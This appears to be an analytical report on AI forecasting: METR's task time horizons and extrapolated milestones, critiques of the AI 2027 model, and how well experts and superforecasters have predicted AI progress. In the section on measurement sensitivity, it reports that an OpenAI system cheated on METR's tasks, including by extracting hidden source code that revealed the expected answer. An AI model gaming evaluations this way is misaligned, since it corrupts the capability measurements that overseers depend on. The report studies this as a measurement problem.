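The current set has 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It uses a geometric mean, so times of one hour and four hours average to two. For the other tasks it relies on experts' estimates or on times from quality checks. An AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) is equivalent to

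P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. The horizon *h* is the task length at which P is 50%, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the system has a 40% chance on a 24-hour task and an 80% chance on a task of about 1 hour 11 minutes. METR's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 are close to these figures.

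A 12-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, and the system usually finishes much faster. It doesn't necessarily mean that the system can do a day and a half of an employee's work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, so its human times are closer to those of a new contractor than to those of someone who knows the project.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave OpenAI's original GPT-4 a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 one of 3 hours 34 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added on 20 February 2026, has a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

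A common milestone is a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Reaching it from 12 hours takes 3.8 doublings, and the date depends heavily on which doubling time a forecaster chooses. The table uses two doubling times from *Time Horizon 1.1* and the rough figure of four months from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

| Doubling time | Period it describes | Wait from 12 to 167 hours | Date, counting from 20 February 2026 |
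|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | About 340 days | January 2027 |
| 4 months | Since 2024, as estimated in mid-2025 | About 460 days | May 2027 |
| 196 days | 2019 to 2025 | About 750 days | March 2028 |

In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered recent systems' horizons by up to 20%, so the two doubling times from January should now be slightly longer. A main author of the method, writing for METR (2026), says the long-run trend originally put the one-month horizon in 2030. Even the date in the slowest row is about two years earlier, because recent systems have improved faster than that trend.

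### Changing what the trend leaves out

In Armstrong's test, a critic imagines either a different outcome with the same past data or different data with the same outcome. The application below is this report's own, not Armstrong's or METR's. It could show that the trend fails because AI systems stop improving on schedule, or that the measurement fails because METR's numbers would change even if the systems didn't.

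If computing power grows more slowly from now on, the outcome will change, even with every past time horizon as METR measured it. Nobody knows how fast computing power will grow, which limits how confident a forecaster can be today.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what a slowdown would do. Their model works in three steps:

1. The horizon depends on the computing power used in training, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.
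2. Algorithms improve through experiments, and the limit on experiments is computing power, not researchers.
3. Both computing power and horizons grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so the horizon's growth rate must be proportional to that of computing power.

If computing power grows half as fast, the horizon's doubling time therefore rises from 7 months to 14. The researchers then used OpenAI's spending projections, under which growth in its computing power slows from about 2028. In that scenario, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because that milestone is further away and more of the progress towards it falls in the slow period.

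The second step is the most disputable. It rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster without more chips. Such a singularity could eliminate the delays. Human labour matters less. When the researchers added it to the model, halving the growth of computing power cut the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

They also tested one of the model's predictions on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family share the same algorithms but used different amounts of computing power. Ten times the computing power gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long, and the relationship was similar in both families. Gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for such diminishing returns, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. The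 researchers acknowledge that two families are limited evidence, but most extrapolations are published with even less evidence about what causes the trend.

Their 2029 baseline came from the slower, long-run trend. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon reaches one month by early 2028 under all three doubling times in the table, about when the projected slowdown begins. A slowdown then would affect forecasts of longer horizons more. Going from 12 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes 7.4 doublings. At 196 days per doubling, that would take until early 2030 even without a slowdown.

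A pause in training would have an effect sooner. If every leading developer stopped improving its systems for six months and then resumed at the old pace, the best system would have a horizon of about 40 hours on the day the 89-day trend predicts 167 hours. On the day the 196-day trend predicts 167 hours, the best system's horizon would be about 88 hours. A pause by one company would matter less, since the trend follows the best systems from any developer.

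The recent pace may also depend on a temporary boost from increased spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, argues that growth in time horizons will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power and its budget can no longer rise so quickly. If so, extending the 89-day trend wrongly assumes that the boost will last.

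Armstrong struggled to find a single change that would have stopped Moore's law. For the horizon trend, a plausible change in the growth of computing power would move some milestones by years, so any forecast based on the trend needs the condition "if computing power keeps growing at its recent rate". But if Whitfill and colleagues are right about what causes the trend, it is good evidence about the future for as long as that condition holds.

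### Same systems, different readings

The second version of the test changes the data but not the outcome. We suppose that the same AI systems existed with the same abilities, but METR had chosen different tasks or scored them differently. METR has already made both kinds of change.

In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228. Its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Lower estimates for old systems and higher ones for new systems make progress look faster, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The two doubling times are based on slightly different groups of systems, but METR attributes the drop mainly to the change in tasks. The estimated doubling time for 2019 to 2025 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept the old measurements for the earliest systems.

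Long tasks are the weakest part of METR's task set, because METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. If every true horizon were half as long as reported, the doubling time would be the same, and each milestone would arrive one doubling later. But if METR overestimates human times only for the long tasks, recent systems will look too capable compared with older ones, and progress will look faster than it was.

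The fitting method can also lower a model's 50% horizon when the model's record improves. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes fails tasks that should be easy. These failures flatten the fitted curve, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

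A few tasks can make as much difference. Without the public tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on five public tasks in AI research. METR found no sign that it had memorised them. *How to game the METR plot* describes an earlier case where Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but on none lasting two to four. METR's curve gave the model a horizon of 59 minutes, and the set then contained only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours.

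These are sensitivity analyses of the measurement, and their results mostly fall within METR's wide error ranges. The drop to 7 hours 11 minutes would delay the one-month milestone by about 66 days at the fastest doubling time, or about 145 days at the slowest. Switching from the fastest doubling time to the slowest would delay the milestone much more, by about 410 days.

Cheating is a much bigger problem. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public system it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the system extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the horizon in two other ways.

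| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% range | Wait until 167 hours at 89 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | About 340 days |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | About 110 days |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Already passed |

The same system is either almost a year short of the milestone or already beyond it, depending on the scoring rule. METR considers none of the three estimates robust, and the set contains no task longer than 30 hours that could settle the matter. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing systems, based partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was reasonable, but the conclusion can't be used to confirm the trend, because METR relied on the trend to reach it.

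Different kinds of work also give very different horizons. METR's main author reports that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, while those for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. If computer-use horizons also doubled every 89 days, they would lag behind the software ones by about 470 to 590 days. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects more broadly that the software tasks are contrived and that the people timed on them were a small, biased sample. A forecaster therefore needs further evidence to infer from a 167-hour horizon on METR's tasks that a system can do a month of anyone's work, though none of this shows that AI progress will slow.

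### The AI 2027 timelines model

Forecasters have built larger models on METR's data. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI becoming superintelligent during 2027. Its supporting model forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineers at the leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two methods extends the trend in METR's 80% horizon until it reaches the length the forecasters think such a coder would need.

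The forecasters gave about 45% weight to growth that speeds up over time. The horizon starts at 15 minutes and takes 4.5 months to double, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then finite:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the starting horizon does not appear in this calculation. According to titotal, when another reader lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035 because the full model also includes slower kinds of growth.

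The starting point matters little on the accelerating curve. Without the model's extra speed-up from AI doing research, the horizon takes 28 months to grow from 15 minutes to 167 hours. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times lower, it takes 45 months. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the lower start would add more than 13 years.

Armstrong's test assumes that a non-causal model's forecast changes when its data change. Here a huge change in the data barely changed the forecast, which depended mostly on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The horizon would become infinite after 90 months if the reduction were 5%, and after 30 months if it were 15%. The original model included no uncertainty about the 10% figure.

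AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also assume a longer first doubling time, because the ease of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is. On this view, the whole curve should shift to a later date. If the true starting horizon was 7.5 minutes, which is well within METR's usual range of error, changing only that number delays the 167-hour horizon by less than two months, while shifting the whole curve delays it by five months.

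This answers the nanosecond example well but doesn't justify the 10%. To support that figure, the authors argue that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so growth must eventually become faster than exponential if such an AI is ever built. They also expect skills such as planning and correcting mistakes to carry over from one long task to another. The first argument doesn't show when growth would accelerate, and the second is based largely on the authors' intuitions about coding projects. METR's main author notes that in a later version of the model, changing the rate of acceleration can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data for choosing the rate.

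titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data. They matched past horizons almost equally well, but by 2030 one was infinite and the other was only a few months. Six possible curves, some of which ignored part of the data, put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. This is close to Armstrong's first operation, since the past stays the same while the outcome changes. The authors of *AI 2027* agreed with this part of the critique, and answered that a flawed model is still better than intuition alone.

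The two sides disagreed more about how closely a model should match the past. titotal extended the curves back in time and found that the accelerating one fitted earlier horizons badly. The AI Futures Project traced this mostly to a programming bug, and says that the accelerating curve fits much better without it. Fixing the bug moved the median date by about nine months. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few of the project's own, moved one forecaster's median for this method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. That change required no new evidence about AI, so a reader in April 2025 would have been wrong to think METR's data implied the original date.

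### Who graded the predictions

*AI 2027* also made predictions about 2025, which two of its authors graded in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that AI had progressed at 58 to 66% of the pace in the scenario. One clear miss was the prediction of an 85% score by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.

The result depends on how the authors combined the predictions. The lower figures average over categories. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and the median prediction gives 84%. The authors preferred the less flattering method because they think these higher figures are a worse guide. An event that the scenario placed 24 months after publication would arrive after 37 months at a pace of 65%, or after 29 months at a pace of 84%.

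Part of the shortfall may come from a poor estimate of the starting point. A comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, apparently by a team member, says the scenario overestimated how much AI was already speeding up programmers in early 2025. A later METR study showed this. The speedup could then have grown a good deal during 2025 and still ended the year below the predicted level, which would be graded as slow progress.

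At 65% of the original pace, the scenario's rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project expects computing power and staff to grow more slowly, so it puts the advance between mid-2028 and mid-2030. When the project published its grades, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. These later dates account for the slower growth in computing power and staff, which METR's trend leaves out.

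Lifland and Kokotajlo chose the questions, made the predictions and graded the results, and they had a reputation at stake. But they published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction and how they resolved it, so an outsider can repeat the grading with different weights.

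## Do AI experts predict AI better than others?

Most of the people who argue over METR's trend know a great deal about AI. That is a reason to trust their forecasts only if people who know AI predict it better than people who don't. Armstrong and Sotala tried to find out in 2012, using 257 predictions about AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had collected from literature going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI.

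The 95 predictions came in different forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down, so "between 2030 and 2045" would become 2037. If a forecaster named a year with a 50% chance, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median expert's date. A few forecasters gave dates only for a weaker AI or a superintelligent one. He didn't adjust those dates because the two kinds were about equally common. Vague phrases required judgement. "During this century", written in 2001, gives 2050 if it is read as a range and 2100 if it is read as a deadline.

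Single-year predictions are easy to compare, but they don't show how sure each forecaster was. Someone certain of 2050 and someone who thought every year from 2020 to 2080 equally likely would both be recorded as 2050.

### Always twenty years away

The forecasts were often fifty years apart, and seven of the predicted dates fell after 2100. Two forecasts fifty years apart can't both be nearly right, so many of these forecasters must be badly wrong, though we can't tell from the database which ones.

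In the database, 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the forecaster was writing, which fits the old joke that it is always about twenty years away. The cynical explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make a forecaster's work seem important, and far enough away that nobody will check the forecast during their career. The count is consistent with that explanation but doesn't show why forecasters chose those dates, and Armstrong and Sotala treated it as only weak evidence that forecasters favor predictions of about twenty years at all.

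They also tested another cynical theory, the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people expect AI to arrive at the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after it, about nine would have landed there by chance, so the theory gets almost no support. The law is narrower than the claim that people expect AI at some point in their lifetimes. A thirty-year-old who predicts AI in twenty years fits that claim without expecting AI near the end of life.

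Armstrong and Sotala's paper became best known for comparing experts with non-experts. It covered 62 predictions by experts and 33 by non-experts, and graphs of how long each group expected to wait for AI looked almost identical. The expected wait was 16 to 25 years in 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the others. Both graphs also resembled one for 15 older predictions whose dates had already passed. Armstrong and Sotala saw no indication that experts added any value on this question.

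### A misread column

That comparison was a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, found that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It had eight columns for how the forecaster had arrived at the prediction, including one for "expert authority" (Grace 2016, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*). Exactly 62 predictions had that label and 33 did not. Sotala thought that someone must have read this column as a list of experts, and he and Armstrong agreed that the finding rested on an error.

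"Expert authority" seems to have meant that a prediction relied only on an expert's intuition. An expert who built a model therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on experts counted as an expert. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter was among the non-experts and the journalist Brad Darrach among the experts. Five people, including Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Grace found only about ten labels obviously doubtful, plus some 30 entries that were doubtful for other reasons, so the label was somewhat related to expertise. She still thought it too loose to support a conclusion about experts.

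Armstrong then regrouped the data by the forecasters' occupations. In the table, "AGI researchers" are people who work specifically on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
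| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups no longer look alike, but they are tiny. Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse, and his percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions. On those numbers, 7 of 13 AGI researchers and 6 of 22 other AI researchers chose the range from 10 to 25 years. If both kinds of researcher had been equally likely to choose it, we would expect about five of the 13 AGI researchers to do so, which means two predictions account for most of the contrast. People who think AGI is close also have more reason to work on it, so their optimism may have come before their expertise.

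The predictions still disagree widely after the correction, because that finding never depended on the labels. They also still cluster, but less tightly. In the original data, 36% of predictions fell within a ten-year band, while in the regrouped data the same share spans fifteen years. Armstrong still saw this clustering in every group except "others".

The resemblance to failed predictions doesn't depend on the labels either, but it was never strong evidence. A forecast made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if it predicted AI within 22 years. Any list of failed forecasts will therefore include few that predicted a long wait, whatever the forecasters were thinking.

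Human-level AI had not arrived, so even with perfect labels, the database could show only whether experts predicted different dates from other people. To find out whether experts' predictions are more accurate, we need forecasts on questions whose answers are now known.

### A tournament with 38 answers

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute compared experts with superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy in earlier tournaments. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. They made forecasts over four months and, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, had incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that would improve other people's forecasts.

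On the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts forecasting on their own subjects had nearly identical scores, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily explain. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither side materially changed the other's views during four months of sharing arguments, which suggests that the exchange didn't make the groups more alike.

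Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who would have scored at about the 3rd percentile of the participants. The participants also had months of discussion to help them, so the gap does not measure knowledge or skill alone.

The experts did better at predicting AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests how well a model understands long texts.

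| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave these outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but they were still badly surprised. For example, they gave gold at the Olympiad only an 8.6% chance.

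Forecasts of what goes into AI systems suggest one reason for the surprise. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the participants' answers with a model from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Epoch's model had spending on training grow by 34 to 91% a year. The superforecasters' answers implied 6 to 11%, and the experts' 6 to 20%, though "experts" here includes people from other fields. Over five years, spending would multiply by 1.7 at the superforecasters' highest rate, 2.5 at the experts' highest and 4.3 at Epoch's lowest. Both groups also expected training methods to improve more slowly than Epoch did, with the superforecasters expecting the slowest improvement. Participants who thought that spending and better methods drove progress would therefore have expected low scores.

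Both groups had also underestimated benchmark scores before the tournament. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on MATH and other tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that AI experts and superforecasters both guessed much too low at first. By the second year, the AI experts were better calibrated, while the superforecasters still guessed too low. Subject knowledge may help most after a surprise. Forecasters who understand why a model did well on MATH can better judge whether the next model will too, while others may treat the result as a fluke.

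### Formulas and crowds did better still

The typical participant, expert or not, failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that these rules did well because many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, but a forecast of no change in MATH scores would have been badly wrong.

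The result of this kind of comparison can depend on which questions are chosen. Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from its users, analysed its own AI questions and found that its forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. It was responding to a claim that its yes-or-no forecasts were close to chance, and it said this claim depended partly on sampling a small subset of the questions. Metaculus has an interest in the answer, but its objection applies equally to small samples that make forecasters look good.

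Pooling forecasts also made more difference to accuracy than expertise did. The median of the tournament's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual forecast, which is more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups of participants. Over these 38 questions, the median of a mixed crowd would have been a better guide than one good AI expert, though it did not beat the trend line either.

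### Scores and consequences in 2025

A later survey shows that people who follow AI would not always have improved their forecasts by raising them, though the tournament's AI results might suggest otherwise. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, invited people to predict how far AI would progress by the end of the year. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 421 people took part, and 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI. Four-fifths of those had five years of experience or less, so about 15% of all participants had more. Half of the participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, much earlier than most experts do.

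The benchmarks in the table test machine-learning research (RE-Bench), programming (SWE-bench Verified), computer security (Cybench), use of an ordinary computer (OSWorld) and difficult mathematics (FrontierMath).

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
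| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Some people who underestimated the Cybench score thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores, because high scores would suggest that their systems could carry out cyberattacks. This judgement about companies' behaviour made their forecasts of a technical score worse.

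Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark on which *AI 2027* also missed. Scores were already high when the year began, and forecasters expected them to rise by about 16 points, but they rose by about nine. The forecasters had sensible reasons to expect more, since companies competed hard on this benchmark and scores on other tests had tended to climb quickly towards the maximum. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, because earlier analyses had put the error rate at 5 to 10%. But in February 2026 OpenAI released an audit that makes this explanation more plausible. Of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, so the forecasters may have misjudged the benchmark more than the AI systems.

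The forecasts had larger errors on questions about AI's effects outside the test set. The companies' revenue was $30.4 billion, almost twice the forecast. Part of this error came from the starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many participants assumed revenue would keep growing by a factor of two to three each year, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Participants also overestimated the rise in public concern, expecting about 1.6 percentage points when the actual rise was about 0.2.

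The survey also covered OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its own systems are. Participants gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Many had doubted that a model could give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. Participants gave a 60% chance of a smaller increase for cybersecurity and a 65% chance of one for the ability to act without supervision, and both happened.

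Revenue depends on customers, and public concern depends on what else voters are worried about. Experience in machine learning gives little practice at judging either. Kahneman and Klein described similarly uneven expertise in financial analysts. Epoch AI also suggests a simpler reason, which is that forecasters can extend years of benchmark scores but have poorer data on AI's wider effects.

Epoch AI's survey didn't compare AI professionals with outsiders, so it can't show how much knowledge of AI helped. It does show that knowledgeable people can be close on test scores but far off on AI revenue in the same year.

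### What researchers and the expert panel expect

AI Impacts also surveys AI researchers, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) presents its 2023 survey. Asking published researchers directly avoids the labelling problem of the 2012 database. But nobody seems to have checked the surveys' shorter-range predictions against what happened, so for now they are evidence of what researchers believe, not of how well they predict.

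The Forecasting Research Institute has started a panel that should eventually provide such scores. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, universities and policy. Many of the questions are about AI's effects. For example, the median expert expects that by 2030 AI will use 7% of American electricity, assist in 18% of American working hours and provide daily companionship to 15% of adults.

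The panel's early answers limit how much subject knowledge can affect accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy. If computer scientists and economists give the same forecasts, they will get the same scores, even if the computer scientists know more about AI. Experts and superforecasters also differed little, and where they did, the experts tended to expect more progress. The general public expected much less progress than the experts, and the heads of leading AI companies expected significantly more.

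So far, the experts seem to be making the same mistake as in 2022. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute judges from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The two groups now almost agree on the largest question, which is when AGI will arrive. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave a 9% chance, and superforecasters 1%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median dates for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The two questions define AGI differently, so comparing the answers doesn't show how far either group moved, but a reader can no longer assume that superforecasters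 are more sceptical than experts.

One of the panel's questions was when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' forecasts with those that superforecasters made in 2024. On this question, the superforecasters were the people who knew the subject. Their median answer was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2033 for the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to publicise an answer that reflects well on them. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably drawn level. One of them ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets. The question is still open because it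 asked when AI would win, not when it would draw level, but 2028 now looks the closest of the three dates. That fits the idea that knowing a subject helps people make predictions about it.

### Four successes or one

The tournament's four AI outcomes allow a rough estimate of how strongly the evidence favours the experts. Suppose a reader began with no preference between the two groups' views of AI progress. Dividing the experts' probability for each outcome by the superforecasters' gives 2.3 for MATH, 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for the Olympiad. If the outcomes were independent, the reader could multiply these ratios:

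2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

Odds of 65 to 1 would be close to conclusive. But language models improved faster than expected, and that one development lies behind all four results. If the four amount to a single event, the evidence is worth only about one typical ratio, the fourth root of 65, or 2.8 to 1. The truth is probably in between. As a rule of thumb, *n* questions whose results correlate at ρ carry about as much information as

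n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With four questions and an assumed correlation of 0.5, that is 1.6 questions, and the odds come to about 5 to 1. This is a reason to lean towards the experts on benchmarks, and a weak basis for ignoring everyone else.

It also isn't clear that the experts led on AI because they knew more. Their overall scores were no better than the superforecasters', so they must have done worse on other subjects, including climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and experts 600,000.

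In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate where progress was fast and less accurate where it was slow. People who choose a field may just be more optimistic about it, so when progress is fast, it is hard to tell whether their forecasts were accurate because of knowledge or optimism.

Questions on which AI progressed more slowly than forecast would help to separate experts' knowledge from their optimism. If experts had both, they should have given lower forecasts than superforecasters on at least some of those questions. None of the four outcomes fell short in this way. The 2025 survey does include a benchmark on which progress was overestimated, but it had no superforecasters to compare. Steinhardt's second year is the best sign of real knowledge, because the researchers' calibration improved while the superforecasters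 continued to underestimate progress. But scores were rising quickly, so simply raising every forecast would also have helped.

An AI researcher's forecast of next year's score on a named benchmark therefore deserves somewhat more weight than an equally careful outsider's, and both are worth checking against the trend line. The forecasting questions settled so far give no similar reason to prefer AI researchers' forecasts of revenue or public opinion.

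## Can long-range predictors be judged in advance?

Unlike a forecast of next year's benchmark scores, a forecast of human-level AI may take decades to check, so readers need some way to tell now which forecasters will be right. Two documents from the early years of AI show how difficult this is. In 1955, four leading scientists wrote a careful plan that badly underestimated how hard AI would be. Ten years later, a philosopher with no standing in the field wrote a mocking attack on AI research that foresaw many of the field's difficulties.

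### A plan with all the good signs

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten people work together for two months to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could solve, and improve themselves. They divided the work into seven topics, including language, networks of artificial neurons, self-improvement and the role of randomness in creativity.

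Armstrong and colleagues tried to judge the plan as a reader in 1955 would have. This is difficult because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were. People even misremember their own failed predictions as correct, so the researchers relied on what forecasters wrote at the time and ignored later explanations.

Judged that way, the plan looked excellent. Claude Shannon had founded information theory, Marvin Minsky had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve cells, and Nathaniel Rochester had designed the IBM 701, an early mass-produced computer. They had a good idea of what computers could do. Machines were already doing calculations that otherwise only very able people could do, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to manage English, which any child can learn. Nobody had yet recognised what researchers now call Moravec's paradox, that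 high-level reasoning is often easy for computers, while seeing and moving, which people do without effort, are very hard.

A critic in 1955 could still have found weak points. Philosophers had long pointed out how complicated the mind is, and the early successes might have come from the easiest problems. The IBM 701 had only 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes, so anyone who expected such machines to match people had to assume that most of the brain's activity was unnecessary. McCarthy and colleagues thought the main obstacle was that people couldn't write good enough programs, not that the machines lacked capacity, which now looks wrong. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, contains 175 billion adjustable numbers, more than two million for every bit of the 701's memory. A far smaller program might do the same work, but nobody has found one.

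It is less clear that the written prediction failed. The organisers expected only "a significant advance" on one or more of the problems. By 1957 a program called the Logic Theorist had proved 38 of 52 theorems from a classic work on the foundations of mathematics. Even Dreyfus (1965), a critic of the field, acknowledged this success in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. A generous judge could count it as a significant advance. Armstrong and colleagues still call the predictions very wrong, because every task proved much harder than the organisers implied, and add that nobody had completed any of them by 2014.

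That remark is now out of date. Machines use language well enough to pass for a person in a five-minute Turing test, and they solve problems that only people could solve in 1955, including competition mathematics. They can only partly improve themselves, because they can do some machine-learning research but people still direct it. Researchers still disagree about whether AI systems form concepts as people do. The organisers were right that much of this was possible, but it took decades longer than they expected.

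The 1955 Dartmouth proposal for research on artificial intelligence was based on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. This was only half right. Nobody has written down precise rules for what makes a sentence polite or a joke funny. Developers instead precisely describe a way to learn, and the system learns such things from examples.

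### What an outsider could check

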